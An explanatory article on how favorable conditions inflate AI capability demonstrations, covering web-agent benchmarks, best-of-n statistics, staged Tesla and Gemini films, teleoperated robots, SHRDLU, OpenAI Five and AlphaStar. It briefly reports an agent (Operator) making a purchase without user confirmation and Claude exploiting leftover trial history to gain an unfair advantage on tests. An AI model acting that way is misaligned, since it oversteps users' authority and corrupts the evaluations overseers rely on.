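# Judging AI Capability Demonstrations Staged Under Favorable Conditions

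## What a demonstration is and how its conditions can make it easier

A capability demonstration is a public showing or reported result offered as evidence that an AI system can do something. It may be a film, a live event, a test score or a solved mathematical problem. The general statement it supports, such as "this agent can book travel", is a capability claim. The developer usually chooses the task, the tools, the number of tries and the method of judging, and the choices that raise the chance of success are called favorable conditions. These are not in themselves a sign of bad faith, since every test has conditions of some kind. Lawrence Chan's *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* (2024) points out that exaggerated claims can result from the difficulty of knowing how well a model performs.

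### One booking, nine conditions

Suppose a company releases a two-minute film in which a user asks an AI agent (a model that works toward a goal step by step through software) to book a return flight from Boston to Denver. The agent opens a travel website, picks a flight, pays, and reaches a page that reads "Booking confirmed".

The company picked the task. Booking a plain return flight is easier for a web agent than getting a refund for a missed connection. The choice of tasks also matters in a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. By early 2025 some developers were reporting success rates near 90% on WebVoyager, a benchmark of web tasks. For *An Illusion of Progress?*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) built a deliberately crude agent that typed a query into Google and clicked through to a result. It solved 51% of a sample of 100 WebVoyager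 tasks. On a new set of 300 tasks across 136 websites, the best agent they tried, OpenAI's Operator, solved 61%, and four of the other five solved about 30%. Those agents are long out of date, but the drop suggests how much easy tasks and a lenient automatic judge can together raise a score.

The same task can also be made easier or harder. An agent told to "get me home before Saturday's recital, cheaply" has much more to decide than one told to "book flight 212 on May 3". In the new set, Operator completed 83% of the tasks that took a person five steps or fewer, compared with 61% overall. Wording also affects difficulty. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) counts it as a defect if an agent can cancel a subscription but fails when the user asks to "end my plan".

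The environment can also make a demonstration easier. The website in the film might be the live one, or a copy with no pop-ups or sold-out fares. Xue and colleagues' stricter test was still easier than the open web, because it left out sites with strong bot protection and started each agent at the right address. Rabanser and colleagues propose checking the effect of the environment directly by rerunning the tasks with tool failures, or with harmless changes such as reordered data fields, and measuring what fraction of the original score remains.

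The agent runs in a harness, the software around a model that sets its tools, its memory between steps and the form of its inputs. One harness might make the agent click through pages as a person would, and another might connect it directly to the airline's booking system. The choice of harness can affect scores. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026), a purpose-built harness outscored a general one in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard, a test of reproducing published research.

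Contamination can also make a demonstration easier. It is the presence of test questions or their answers in the material a model learned from or can look up. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, distinguishes these two routes because an agent with internet access can find the solution to a test written after its training ended. Kapoor and colleagues found a third route in the official code for an airline customer-service benchmark. The code included an agent whose instructions contained actual test tasks as worked examples, and they had to discard its results. The usual remedy is a held-out test, whose tasks the developer has not seen. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* (2026) describes a current one, which the US standards agency NIST runs on data it withholds from developers.

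Human help is easy to miss in a video. Someone may have logged in beforehand, closed a cookie banner, or rephrased the request after the agent took a wrong turn. Having a person approve payments is a sensible safeguard, since Operator once made a purchase without the user's confirmation, but that person may also catch the agent's mistakes. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) therefore says a test record must state the boundary between human and agent, along with the model, prompts, tools and memory.

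A film of a demonstration may show the sixth take and leave out the first five. Making n attempts and submitting or reporting only the best one is called best-of-n.

The scoring method determines what counts as success. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (2026) distinguishes an agent's statement that it has booked a flight from the outcome, which is whether a reservation exists in the database. Even a reservation may not be enough, since Kapoor and colleagues found agents that booked flights with the wrong credit card. Automatic judges add errors of their own. Xue and colleagues built one on GPT-4o that put Operator's success rate at 72%, while human reviewers put it at 61%.

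If the film's caption reads "faster than a travel agent", the company needs a human baseline, meaning the measured performance of people on the same tasks. The comparison depends on whether those people were professionals or first-time visitors, and whether they had the same tools. Editing can also hide how long the system took. Operator took 2.6 times as many steps as the human reference on the tasks it completed, and up to 44 minutes on difficult ones. Comparisons with rival systems can mislead when test conditions differ. Chan noticed that OpenAI's announcement of GPT-4o compared its score of 88.7% on a knowledge test with rivals' scores. GPT-4o had been given a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning, and the rivals had not. Under the rivals' method, it scored 87.2%.

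Last, the company chose to publish this film. If it also tried the agent on 39 other routes, the denominator, the total number of tasks or attempts that produced the announced successes, is 40. Viewers who don't know the denominator cannot correct for a selection effect, the distortion caused by picking the reported results from a larger set.

### Four claims that one film might support

People can read the film as evidence for different claims. The most modest is an existence claim, that the system did this once. A rate claim specifies how often the system succeeds at this task under stated conditions. A range claim is that it also succeeds at other tasks and in other environments. A comparison claim is that it does better than a rival or a person.

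A model that can complete a task may still fail at it often. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) tested recent models on 507 business tasks, with 20 attempts at each task. Kimi-K3 solved 93.89% of the tasks at least once, the best result of any model, but its estimated chance of succeeding all 20 times, averaged over the tasks, was 17.60%. Claude Opus 5 did best on that measure, with 47.53%. GPT-6 Astra ranked fifth on single attempts and second on succeeding all 20 times, so even a claim that one model is better than another depends on which rate it uses.

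A model's success rate on one set of questions doesn't establish how well it would do on similar questions. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, measured on the questions in the set, from generalized accuracy across the wider universe of similar questions. Generalized accuracy is more uncertain because the benchmark questions are only a sample of that universe. Two models can therefore differ significantly on the benchmark even when the data don't show which would do better on the wider universe of questions.

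Each condition of the booking film threatens some claims more than others.

| Condition | Claims most at risk | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Range | Other travel tasks may be harder |
| Version of the task | Range, comparison | A rival may have faced a harder version |
| Environment | Range | A tidy copy leaves out what goes wrong on live sites |
| Tools and memory | Range, comparison; existence if the answer leaked | The harness or a stored answer may have done the work |
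| Human help | Existence, rate | A person may have done part of the task |
| Number of attempts | Rate, comparison | One success may conceal many failures |
| Scoring | All four | The "success" may not be one |
| Human comparison | Comparison | The people may have been unskilled or badly equipped |
| Published results | Rate, range, comparison | The failures may be missing |

An existence claim, meaning a claim that a system did a task at least once, is hard to refute. If the system completed a simple task on an easy website on its sixth try, it still completed the task. Only hidden help, a leaked answer or bad scoring can invalidate the claim. For a hard enough task, such as an unsolved problem in mathematics, people may only want to know whether the system succeeded once.

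### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Let p be the chance that a single attempt succeeds. If attempts are independent, all n of them fail with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

With p = 0.2 and n = 6, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.8^6, or about 74%. An agent that fails four times out of five will therefore usually produce a successful recording within six attempts. The chance that all six attempts succeed is 0.2^6, or about one in 15,600.

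Researchers call the at-least-one measure pass@k, where k is the number of attempts. In practice p is unknown, so they estimate pass@k from N recorded attempts with C successes. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) gives the standard unbiased estimator, 1 − (N−C choose k)/(N choose k), where the fraction is the share of all groups of k recorded attempts that contain no success. For 2 successes in 10 attempts and k = 6, this gives 1 − 28/210, or about 87%. Putting the observed rate of 0.2 into the simple formula gives 74%. On average, that shortcut underestimates pass@k when there are few recorded attempts.

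Independence is a strong assumption. Repeated runs can share a prompt, a cached state or a difficulty in the task itself, as *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) points out, and then they tend to fail together. Suppose the travel site uses two page layouts, each on half of all days, and the agent succeeds 40% of the time with one and never with the other. Its average success rate is still 0.2. But six takes on a randomly chosen day yield at least one success with probability ½ × (1 − 0.6^6), or about 48%, compared with 74% if the takes were independent. If all six takes always succeed or fail together, the probability is 20%, the same as for a single take.

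Earlier attempts can also make later ones easier. Anthropic saw its model Claude gain an unfair advantage on some internal tests by reading the history left by earlier trials. The formula doesn't cover that case because it applies only when each attempt starts from the same clean state.

Showing the best of n attempts is fair when a reliable checker picks the best one and users will have the same checker. A programmer whose tests catch every faulty program can let an agent try six times and lose only time and computing costs, which should be reported. The demonstration is misleading when an employee watches six attempts and releases the good one without mentioning the rest, because viewers credit the agent with the employee's judgment. A customer gets only one attempt, and making six attempts with a real credit card might buy six tickets.

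Many checkers fall between these cases. Suppose a checker accepts every right answer and one in ten wrong answers. At p = 0.2, the probability is 0.2 that an attempt is right and accepted, and 0.08 that it is wrong but accepted, so 29% of accepted answers are wrong. At p = 0.01, 91% are wrong. This is why *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) treats an occasional accepted run as insufficient evidence of capability when false answers can pass. Drawing more candidate answers widens the search but doesn't make the checker more accurate.

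### Conditions that are too harsh

Conditions can also make a demonstration harder. The agent may fail at the Denver flight task because the test site crashed or because the company cut it off after two minutes. On three benchmarks that Kapoor and colleagues examined, agents ran into at least one obstacle caused by the environment, such as a crashing browser or an unavailable file, in roughly 40% of failed tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, but a researcher at Anthropic then found, among other faults, that the grader rejected "96.12" where it expected "96.124991…". With the faults fixed and a less restrictive harness, the score rose to 95%.

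Limits on computing can also make a system look less capable than it is, and the effect is harder to notice. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of a skilled person's work, that the model can complete 80% of the time. In AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026), the best models' time horizon on short hacking tasks rose from roughly 2 hours to 14 when the budget rose from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. If the score is still rising when the budget runs out, it is a lower bound on what the system can do. However, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) found that more computing brought strong gains in mathematics and hacking but weaker ones on some other benchmarks.

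Evaluators use the term elicitation for finding settings that bring out what a model can do. It can make a model look better than it is if they adjust the settings on the same questions they report. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from an international network of government evaluators, recommends tuning on one set of tasks and reporting results on another. A very low score needs as much care as a very high one. When a leading model fails a task in all 100 trials, Anthropic advises checking the task first, because the usual cause is a broken test.

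## Filmed demonstrations of cars, chatbots and robots

Court testimony, a company blog post and unnamed insiders later revealed conditions that viewers hadn't seen in three well-known demonstrations, two by Tesla and one by Google.

### Tesla's self-driving film, 2016

In October 2016 Tesla released a video of a Model X driving in California with a man in the driver's seat. According to its caption, he was there only for legal reasons and "the car is driving itself". Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, tweeted that the car went through city streets and along a highway with "no human input at all", then found a parking spot.

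Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's director of Autopilot software, gave a fuller account in sworn testimony for a lawsuit over a fatal crash in 2018. Jin (2023) reported on the transcript for Reuters in *Tesla video promoting self-driving was staged, engineer testifies*. Tesla had mapped the route in three dimensions beforehand, from a house in Menlo Park to its headquarters in Palo Alto. Drivers took over during test runs. When the team tried to show the car parking itself with no driver, a test car hit a fence in Tesla's parking lot. A lawyer asked Elluswamy whether the film showed the Autopilot that customers had at the time, and he answered, "It does not." The customers' version couldn't stop at a red light, for example. The New York Times had reported the mapping and the collision with the fence in 2021, but from anonymous sources.

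The interventions Jin describes happened in test runs, so the car may well have driven the released take by itself. That would show that it could drive one route with the considerable help of a detailed map, but not that it could drive on unmapped roads. Its success rate is also unknown without a count of the runs and interventions.

### Google's Gemini film, 2023

In Google's "Hands-on with Gemini", released in December 2023, a person draws, handles objects and makes gestures while chatting with Gemini, Google's AI model, which seems to watch and reply at once. A note in the film said that Google had cut delays and shortened answers. But Google's staff had given Gemini still frames from the footage and typed questions instead of live video and speech, as the company confirmed for the BBC's *Google admits AI viral video was edited to look better*.

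Google had published much of this on the day of the release. *How it’s Made* (Chen, 2023), a blog post about the film, includes many of the prompts, some of which differ a good deal from what viewers saw.

| Scene | What viewers saw | What Google's staff did |
|---|---|---|
| Hand gestures | Gemini recognizes rock, paper, scissors from silent gestures | Showed all three hand positions together and typed a hint that it was a game |
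| Cups and ball | Gemini follows a ball under moving cups | Gave the starting position and two worked examples, then stills of a third swap |
| Planets | Gemini corrects the order of three drawings | Told Gemini to consider the distance from the sun |
| Map | Gemini invents a guessing game | Typed the rules, with examples of a wrong and a right guess |

These changes matter to different degrees. Cutting pauses affects only what viewers conclude about speed. The hint in the gesture scene made the task easier, because Gemini no longer had to recognize that a game was being played. In the map scene, the prompt supplied what Gemini appeared to invent. Even with the worked examples, Chen wrote, Gemini "won't always get this challenge right" when following the cups. Swapping two empty cups sometimes caused errors.

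The film is still decent evidence that Gemini could reason about pictures with written help, but not that it could hold a live conversation about a moving scene. By 2026 developers could send Gemini audio and video and build real-time conversation into their programs, according to AI Engineer's *Building a Multimodal Study Agent with Gemini*. The film turned out to have depicted a later product fairly accurately, but viewers in 2023 could not have known that.

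### Tesla's Optimus robots, 2024

On October 10, 2024, Tesla's humanoid Optimus robots mingled with guests at a company event in Burbank, California. They poured drinks, gave high fives and played rock, paper, scissors. *Tesla Optimus bots were remotely operated at Cybercab event* (2024), a Bloomberg story published in the Los Angeles Times, cited people familiar with the event who said employees elsewhere had overseen many of these interactions and remotely controlled some of the robots' abilities. The robots did walk by themselves, using AI. One source said Musk had asked for them only about three weeks beforehand, which left too little time to get the software ready.

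Remote operation undermines even the claim that the robot can act on its own at least once, but the event was still evidence about the machine. Its hands could pour a drink under some mixture of human and computer control, and it could walk among guests, whereas people had to carry an early prototype on stage in 2022.

### Films that show a goal

People at both companies have defended these films as showing what the technology could become. A film can also record a first success that engineers hope to make routine. Both are reasonable things to film, and a company needn't wait until a robot is reliable before showing it. Even TechCrunch, which called the Gemini film fake, thought nobody would have minded if the film had opened with a notice calling it a "stylized representation" of the researchers' tests.

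The defense therefore depends on what each company said at the time, and it fails for Tesla's 2016 film. Elluswamy testified that the film was meant to portray "what was possible to build into the system", but the caption and Musk's tweet described what the car was already doing, and neither mentioned the map.

Google's case is more mixed. Oriol Vinyals, who co-led the work on Gemini, said after the criticism that the film illustrated what experiences built with the model "could look like". He also published a version of the planets test without the hint about the sun, although the prompt told Gemini that it was an expert on planets. But the title "Hands-on with Gemini" suggests a real session, and the note in the film disclosed only the shortening. Viewers had to expand the video's description to find the link to Chen's post. Fortune (2023) quoted a Google vice president, Sissie Hsiao, as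 saying that the film was "completely real" because the prompts and responses were. Her defense covers Gemini's answers, but viewers thought they were watching a live exchange.

Some people at the Optimus event saw the robots as a preview. TechSpot reported that many attendees didn't feel misled, and in one guest's video a robot bartender acknowledges that a human is assisting it. But Musk didn't mention the human operators in his webcast remarks. He asked "What can it do?" and answered that it could babysit, mow the lawn and serve drinks. Gene Munster, an investor who still saw potential in the robots, said he had been "fooled".

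### Household robots in 2025 and 2026

The robot maker 1X began taking orders for NEO, a $20,000 humanoid for the home, in October 2025. Joanna Stern of The Wall Street Journal watched one nearly topple over while closing a dishwasher and take two minutes to fold a shirt (quoted in Daring Fireball, *Joanna Stern on the 1X Neo, a Humanoid ‘Robot’ Housekeeper*, 2025). A person wearing a virtual-reality headset was controlling the robot. None of the tasks in her test was autonomous, according to Fortune (2026).

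1X's launch film was more open about this than the older films. Token Runner's *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026) quotes the company's chief executive, Bernt Børnich, as saying the robot was fully autonomous in every scene the film labeled as AI. The reviewer Marques Brownlee counted two such scenes, one of NEO answering the door and one of it putting away dishes. Remote operation is also part of what 1X sells. Owners can book an employee to guide NEO through a chore it doesn't know, and recordings of remote operation become training data. Footage with an operator is therefore fair evidence of the service a buyer gets, though it shows little about the robot's autonomy.

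In October 2026, Token Runner also checked ten videos from robot makers for a statement about autonomy, either in the video or on the maker's page. Three, all from Figure, were labeled autonomous, one was partly labeled, and five had no label. The site couldn't check the one from 1X.

Figure has also published a success rate, which is rarer. In September 2026 its chief executive, Adcock (2026), posted four hours of film of robots working in 30 rented homes in the San Francisco Bay Area. The robots, running a model called Helix 2.5, tidied living rooms, made beds and folded towels. 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026) reports that they succeeded in 237 of 420 blinded trials, or 56%. 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026) describes some unflattering moments in the film, including a robot that misses an object, changes its angle and tries again, and another that spends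 more than five minutes on four towels.

A living room counted as a success only if the robot put away all 13 to 15 toys, and any human intervention for safety made the trial a failure, according to 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*. Figure called the test "zero-shot", meaning without specific training, but only the homes and objects were new. The company had already trained the robots on all three chores in other places. The 56% therefore supports a claim about new homes but doesn't show whether the robots can do other chores. Some of Figure's peers say that the model doesn't generalize at all, according to the headline of 极客公园's *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026). If Figure reported its trials correctly, that claim is too strong.

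Figure chose the chores and ran the trials, so outsiders can't tell how easy the homes were. Its comparison with a second version of the model is less affected by this problem, because easy homes would have been easy for both versions. The second version had the same task training but no earlier training on Figure's large collection of recorded human behavior, and it succeeded 9% of the time.

*HomeBody*, a project by Huh, Gu and colleagues (2026), connected OpenAI's GPT Astra to a Unitree humanoid and let the model choose among ready-made skills such as walking, picking things up and opening drawers. In a kitchen it had not seen or been trained for, the robot cleared up coffee bags, threw out spoiled cartons and fetched medicine that was out of view at the start. This is again a filmed success with no reported success rate, but it is a large advance on Tesla's Optimus event two years earlier,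 where the robots needed human help to serve drinks.

### What a run of successes can show

Suppose a company announces in advance that it will film ten trials and show them all, and the robot succeeds in all ten. Its true success rate could still be below 100%. If the rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of n successes in a row is p^n. The usual 95% lower bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

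p^n = 0.05, so p = 0.05^(1/n).

When a robot succeeds in every trial, the lower bound on its success rate is the rate that would produce such a perfect run one time in twenty. After one success the bound is 5%, which is almost no information. It rises to 74% after 10 successes, but reaches 95% only after 59 and 99% after 299. Even 95% is modest for a household robot, since a machine that does ten chores a day at that rate will fail about once every two days.

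A longer record with failures can be more informative than a short perfect one. Figure's 237 successes in 420 trials give a lower bound of about 52% on the success rate if the trials were independent, compared with 5% for a film of one bed made flawlessly. The trials probably weren't fully independent, because there were about 14 per home, so the real uncertainty is somewhat larger.

This reasoning fails if the company picked the film from many takes. Suppose a robot gets each chore right half the time, and a film shows it doing five in a row without a mistake. A viewer who applies the formula gets a lower bound of 55%, which is above the true rate. The chance of a perfect take is 0.5^5, or about 3%, but by the best-of-n formula, a crew that films 60 takes has an 85% chance of getting at least one. The bound is valid only if the company would have shown the trials however they turned out.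 If the crew can keep filming until a take succeeds, any robot with a success rate above zero will eventually produce the film, so the footage alone gives no useful lower bound.

### Blind comparisons at many sites

Testing robots fairly is slow because someone has to put every object back after each trial, and two laboratories can hardly reproduce each other's lighting and furniture. *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) addresses these problems by comparing pairs of robot policies, the models that turn camera images and instructions into movements. An evaluator at one of seven universities set up any scene and task, ran two policies one after the other from closely matched starting conditions, and recorded which did better, without knowing which policies they were. The researchers collected 612 such comparisons of seven policies. They also ran every policy on every task, 4,284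 runs in all, and found that the paired method came closer to the resulting ranking than conventional testing at a central site did.

In the autumn of 2026, Nguyen, Wang and colleagues ran a much larger project, *RoboColosseum*, in which full-time operators made 5,699 blinded comparisons at 124 sites, including homes, offices, food courts and factories. They tested five specialized robot policies and three general AI models, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7, without training any of them for the particular tasks. No system succeeded more than 13% of the time in any of six task categories, such as stacking things or opening and closing them. The success rate was 30.7% on tasks that people rated 1 to 4 out of 10 for difficulty, and 0.4% on those rated 9 or 10.

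The policy that wins a paired comparison may still be poor. MolmoAct2 had the best comparison score of the five specialized policies in all six categories, yet it completed only 6% to 13% of its tasks. Reliable rankings also need a lot of data. When the researchers randomly split the sites for the cheapest robot arm into two halves, the rankings from each half agreed on only 59% of the pairs of systems, while chance would give 50%.

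The same project measured the effect of easier conditions. For a separate set of tasks, the researchers gave each specialized policy 100 demonstrations per task, recorded on the same robot at the test location. One policy, π0.5, had ranked last of the five on the single-armed robot before this training. Afterward it averaged 84% on that robot and 93.6% on a two-armed one. Training can't explain the whole improvement because the tasks also differed between the two parts of the study, but a company filming a demonstration can arrange both the training and the tasks.

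Even when no failures are left out, a run of successes at one task may be little evidence of how a robot will do at the next. After training, the policy LingBot-VLA v2 opened a drawer in all 25 of its trials. By the formula above, its success rate at that task is probably at least 89%. The same policy, on the same kind of robot and with the same number of training demonstrations, failed to put a marker in a holder in all 25 trials.

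On the humanoid, which was harder still, none of the five policies completed any of the five tasks in 625 trials, although they got between 13% and 23% of the way on average. Figure's 56% doesn't contradict this, because Figure used a different robot, different chores and its own training data. Nguyen and colleagues did not test Helix 2.5.

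## Simplified worlds: SHRDLU, Dota 2 and StarCraft II

Developers can also make a task easier by shrinking the whole world a system acts in. AI researchers have done this openly since the field's early years, because a small world takes little work to build and makes failures easier to trace. The risk is that people will take success there as evidence that the system, or the method behind it, will also cope with a larger world.

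### What the blocks world left out

Around 1970 Terry Winograd, then at MIT, wrote SHRDLU, a program that conversed in typed English about a toy scene on a screen. The scene held a table, a box, colored blocks and pyramids, and a robot hand. A user could tell SHRDLU to find a block taller than the one it was holding and put it into the box. The program worked out what "one" and "it" meant, put down the block in its hand and moved the taller one into the box. It could also learn simple words. After Winograd defined a "steeple" as a stack of two green cubes and a pyramid, SHRDLU built one.

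Winograd (1973) explained in *A Procedural Model of Language Understanding* why he chose such a small subject. People use everything they know about the world to interpret a sentence, so he couldn't study language separately from knowledge. He couldn't give a program all of a person's knowledge, but in a tiny world he could supply nearly everything that mattered.

This made ambiguity much easier to handle. "Put the blue pyramid on the block in the box" can mean that the pyramid is already on a block, or that the block is already in the box. SHRDLU first read "the blue pyramid on the block" as one phrase, found no such pyramid in its database, and switched to the other reading. This worked because the database listed every object and its position. A database of a real room might lack the pyramid only because nobody had recorded it.

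The small world also removed the need for most background knowledge. Winograd gave the example "I dropped a bottle of Coke on the table and it broke." "It" probably means the table if the speaker has just asked for the toolbox, but probably the bottle if the speaker wants furniture polish, which wouldn't fix a broken table. Winograd acknowledged that SHRDLU could do very little of this kind of reasoning.

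In Winograd (1991), *Oral history interview with Terry Allen Winograd*, Winograd recalled working through SHRDLU's famous conversation line by line, so it was not a random sample of what the program could do. He said the program would probably answer a question close to one in the script, but he had never tried to make it usable by other people.

### Dreyfus's argument and the reply

In *What Computers Still Can't Do* (1992), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that SHRDLU gave no reason to expect a program that understood everyday English. He was attacking an assumption of Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, who led AI research at MIT. They believed researchers could describe one area of life at a time as a "micro-world", a small domain that makes sense by itself, and build up from there.

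Minsky and Papert considered a story in which a girl named Janet offers her lollipop for another child's ball. To follow it, a listener has to know about owning, giving, persuading, and how children value sweets and toys. They admitted that the list of necessary concepts seemed endless at first, but judged that it was "only large". Dreyfus saw no grounds for this confidence. Physicists can study a simple system in isolation and add complications later because the same basic laws govern both. Nobody had shown that everyday understanding could be separated into parts and studied in the same way.

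Ownership was Dreyfus's main example. Winograd told SHRDLU that the blue pyramid was his, and the program then answered questions about his property correctly. Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, objected that SHRDLU only checked whether an object had the label "owned". It couldn't recall how someone had acquired a box, or respond differently to a request to move a box that belonged to someone else. Dreyfus argued that even a program that could do these things would not understand owning, because it had no place in the community whose practices make things property.

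*Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain*, by Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, contrasts micro-worlds with the worlds of business and the theater. Those worlds are also limited, but they make sense only to people who already share the everyday world. A blocks world leaves out that shared background, so joining many such worlds together would not produce it. Hubert Dreyfus later used the term "first-step fallacy" for the general error of believing that an early success must lie on the path to the final goal.

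Simplified worlds can be defended on the grounds that science always simplifies. Minsky and Papert openly called their micro-worlds a "fairyland" in a 1970 memo, and argued in a 1973 grant proposal that a new field has to isolate elementary phenomena. In their 1972 *Artificial Intelligence Progress Report*, they similarly defended a program by Thomas Evans that solved geometric analogy puzzles about as well as 15-year-olds. It could solve only that kind of puzzle, but they considered a theory of analogy a necessary step toward a theory of thinking.

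This is a good defense of the research, but a prediction about larger worlds needs separate evidence, which SHRDLU's successors didn't provide. The same 1973 proposal conceded that attempts to extend the program had not gone very far. Winograd later described the AI programs of that period as "brittle".

Another philosopher, John Haugeland, proposed in 1985 to test SHRDLU by offering to trade it a squirtgun for a big red block. The program would not know the word "trade", and any definition of it would contain another word the program did not know. The blog post *John Haugeland on the failure of micro-worlds* (The Universe of Discourse, 2026) describes the same offer to Anthropic's Claude, which the blogger had asked to imagine a blocks world. Claude replied that it had no way to receive a squirtgun, but could simply add a red block if the user wanted one. When the blogger proposed to designate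 the squirtgun as Claude's property, Claude agreed to the trade and joked about using the squirtgun to threaten pyramids.

This was one informal chat, and Claude may have learned from discussions of Haugeland's example, which had been in print for four decades. Still, anyone can now have such a conversation on almost any subject, and nobody had to write a theory of trading first. Language models learned from text about the whole world at once, which fits Dreyfus's view that small worlds were the wrong route. The Dreyfus brothers had argued for giving neural networks, the technology behind today's models, another chance. The test can't show whether Claude understands ownership in Dreyfus's demanding sense.

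### OpenAI Five

Dota 2 is a video game in which two teams of five try to destroy each other's base. Each player controls a hero with its own abilities. OpenAI Five learned the game mainly by playing against itself, and its developers loosened the restrictions in stages.

| Date | Conditions | Opponents | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2018 | Same five heroes on both sides; several items and game mechanics removed | Amateur teams | Began to win |
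| August 5, 2018 | 18 heroes to choose from; more of the normal mechanics | Very strong players, some of them former professionals | Won two games, lost one |
| Later in August 2018 | Normal courier restored | Professional teams at The International, the game's main tournament | Lost both games |
| April 13, 2019 | 17 heroes | OG, the world champions | Won 2–0 |
| April 18–21, 2019 | 17 heroes | 3,193 teams from the public | Won 7,215 of 7,257 games |

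The courier is a unit that carries purchases to the heroes. Before the August tournament, each player had one that enemies couldn't kill, but the tournament restored a courier that could be killed. The system's early wins were lopsided. OpenAI reported that one win, over audience volunteers, took less than 14 minutes, while an even game takes about 45. The system lost its tournament games, though OpenAI described them as close. The courier change can't fully explain these losses, because the opponents were also stronger. The later win over OG doesn't isolate the effect of the change either, because the system had trained for seven more months by then. The single loss on August 5 is weak evidence of a flaw, because the audience had picked a poor set of heroes for the AI.

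The limit on heroes was the most important remaining restriction. The full game had 117 (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019, *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*). After the August losses, OpenAI spent several weeks training the system with up to 25. It learned to play the added heroes at about the level of the top 5% of players, but OpenAI said progress was too slow to reach professional level before the OG match and went back to the smaller pool.

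A small pool also simplifies the draft, in which the teams take turns choosing heroes before play begins. Irpan (2019) calculated the number of possible line-ups with 17 heroes:

C(17,5) × C(12,5) × 2 = 9,801,792,

where C(n,5) is the number of ways to choose five heroes from n. A computer can evaluate all of these, and the 2018 version of OpenAI Five did so to find its safest next pick. With 117 heroes the same formula gives about 45 quadrillion line-ups, so the system would have needed another way to draft. Removing one restriction would have made two parts of the game harder.

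The system still had other help. The developers excluded items that let a player control several units at once, and wrote fixed rules for buying items and running the courier. The game also sent the system all the information visible to its team at every step, while people have to click around the map to find it. Berner and colleagues didn't think this biased the comparison much. They chose not to train on screen images because they wanted to study strategy, and images would have required many times more computation. The match is therefore good evidence about the system's planning and teamwork, but little evidence about whether it could read a busy screen.

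The public trial also gave people many more games in which to find the bots' weaknesses. WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena* reported that OG had tried to exploit those weaknesses, but OG had played only two games. OpenAI knew that clever strategies could beat its earlier one-on-one bot, and wanted to find out if they could also beat the full team. The bots won 99.4% of their games over four days. That figure counts 3,140 abandoned games as wins for the bots, since humans often quit when they were losing. Without those games, the bots won 4,075 of 4,117, or 99.0%, so the scoring rule made little difference.

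People did find weaknesses. It took 459 games for anyone to win, according to GamesBeat, and ONE Esports identified the first winners as Alpha Red, a professional team from Thailand. In all, 29 teams won 42 games. Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019) noted that one team won ten of these in a row by "split-pushing", or attacking in several places at once instead of meeting the enemy in one large fight. A repeatable method like this matters more than its share of the total suggests, because other teams can copy it.

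OpenAI Five's results against thousands of varied opponents supported the claim that it was better than nearly all human teams at a restricted version of Dota 2. The broader claim that it had mastered Dota 2 had weaker support, because OpenAI never showed it winning at a professional level with the full set of heroes.

### AlphaStar

StarCraft II is a war game in which each player gathers resources, builds an army and attacks, usually without seeing most of what the opponent is doing. In January 2019 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, announced that its system AlphaStar had won 5–0 against each of two professionals, Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz.

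Both sides played Protoss, one of the game's three races, on a single map, though TLO normally played a different race. AlphaStar could take in everything visible to its units across the whole map at once, while a person has to move the camera to see beyond one screen. DeepMind pointed out that AlphaStar averaged about 280 actions a minute, fewer than either professional. But that average could include short bursts of very fast, precise control during fights, which many players thought had given it an unfair advantage. The professionals also faced a different version of AlphaStar in each game, so they couldn't learn one opponent's habits.

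DeepMind then trained a version that had to move a camera, and MaNa beat it in a live match on the day of the announcement. He repeatedly threatened its base with a few units in a flying transport. AlphaStar kept pulling its army back to deal with them, which gave him time to build a stronger force.

The camera version's one loss isn't enough to show that the wide view explained the earlier victories. That version had trained for only seven days, half as long as the ones that won 5–0, and MaNa had already played five games against AlphaStar. In DeepMind's internal ratings, the camera version was almost as strong as a version with the wide view.

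*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals et al., 2019) describes a later, better test of AlphaStar. The version tested used a camera view and could make at most 22 distinct actions in any five seconds. It played all three races against people on the game's public ladder, a ranking system that matches players of similar strength. It reached Grandmaster, the highest league, with every race and ranked above 99.8% of players.

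AlphaStar therefore still played at a high level with the camera, the action limit and the wider choice of races. The ladder results gave less support to the impression that it could easily beat top professionals, because a player in the top 0.2% can still lose regularly to the best. The conditions also still favored AlphaStar in one way, because it played anonymously and opponents couldn't prepare for it or share tricks as easily as the public could against OpenAI Five. DeepMind had tried to prepare it for such tricks by training other versions solely to find and exploit weaknesses in the main ones.

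### Removing one simplification at a time

These cases suggest retesting a system under the conditions in which it succeeded, removing one simplification at a time and restoring it before removing the next. If the score barely changes, that simplification was a convenience, but if the score collapses, the original claim has to include the condition, as in "plays at professional level with 17 heroes".

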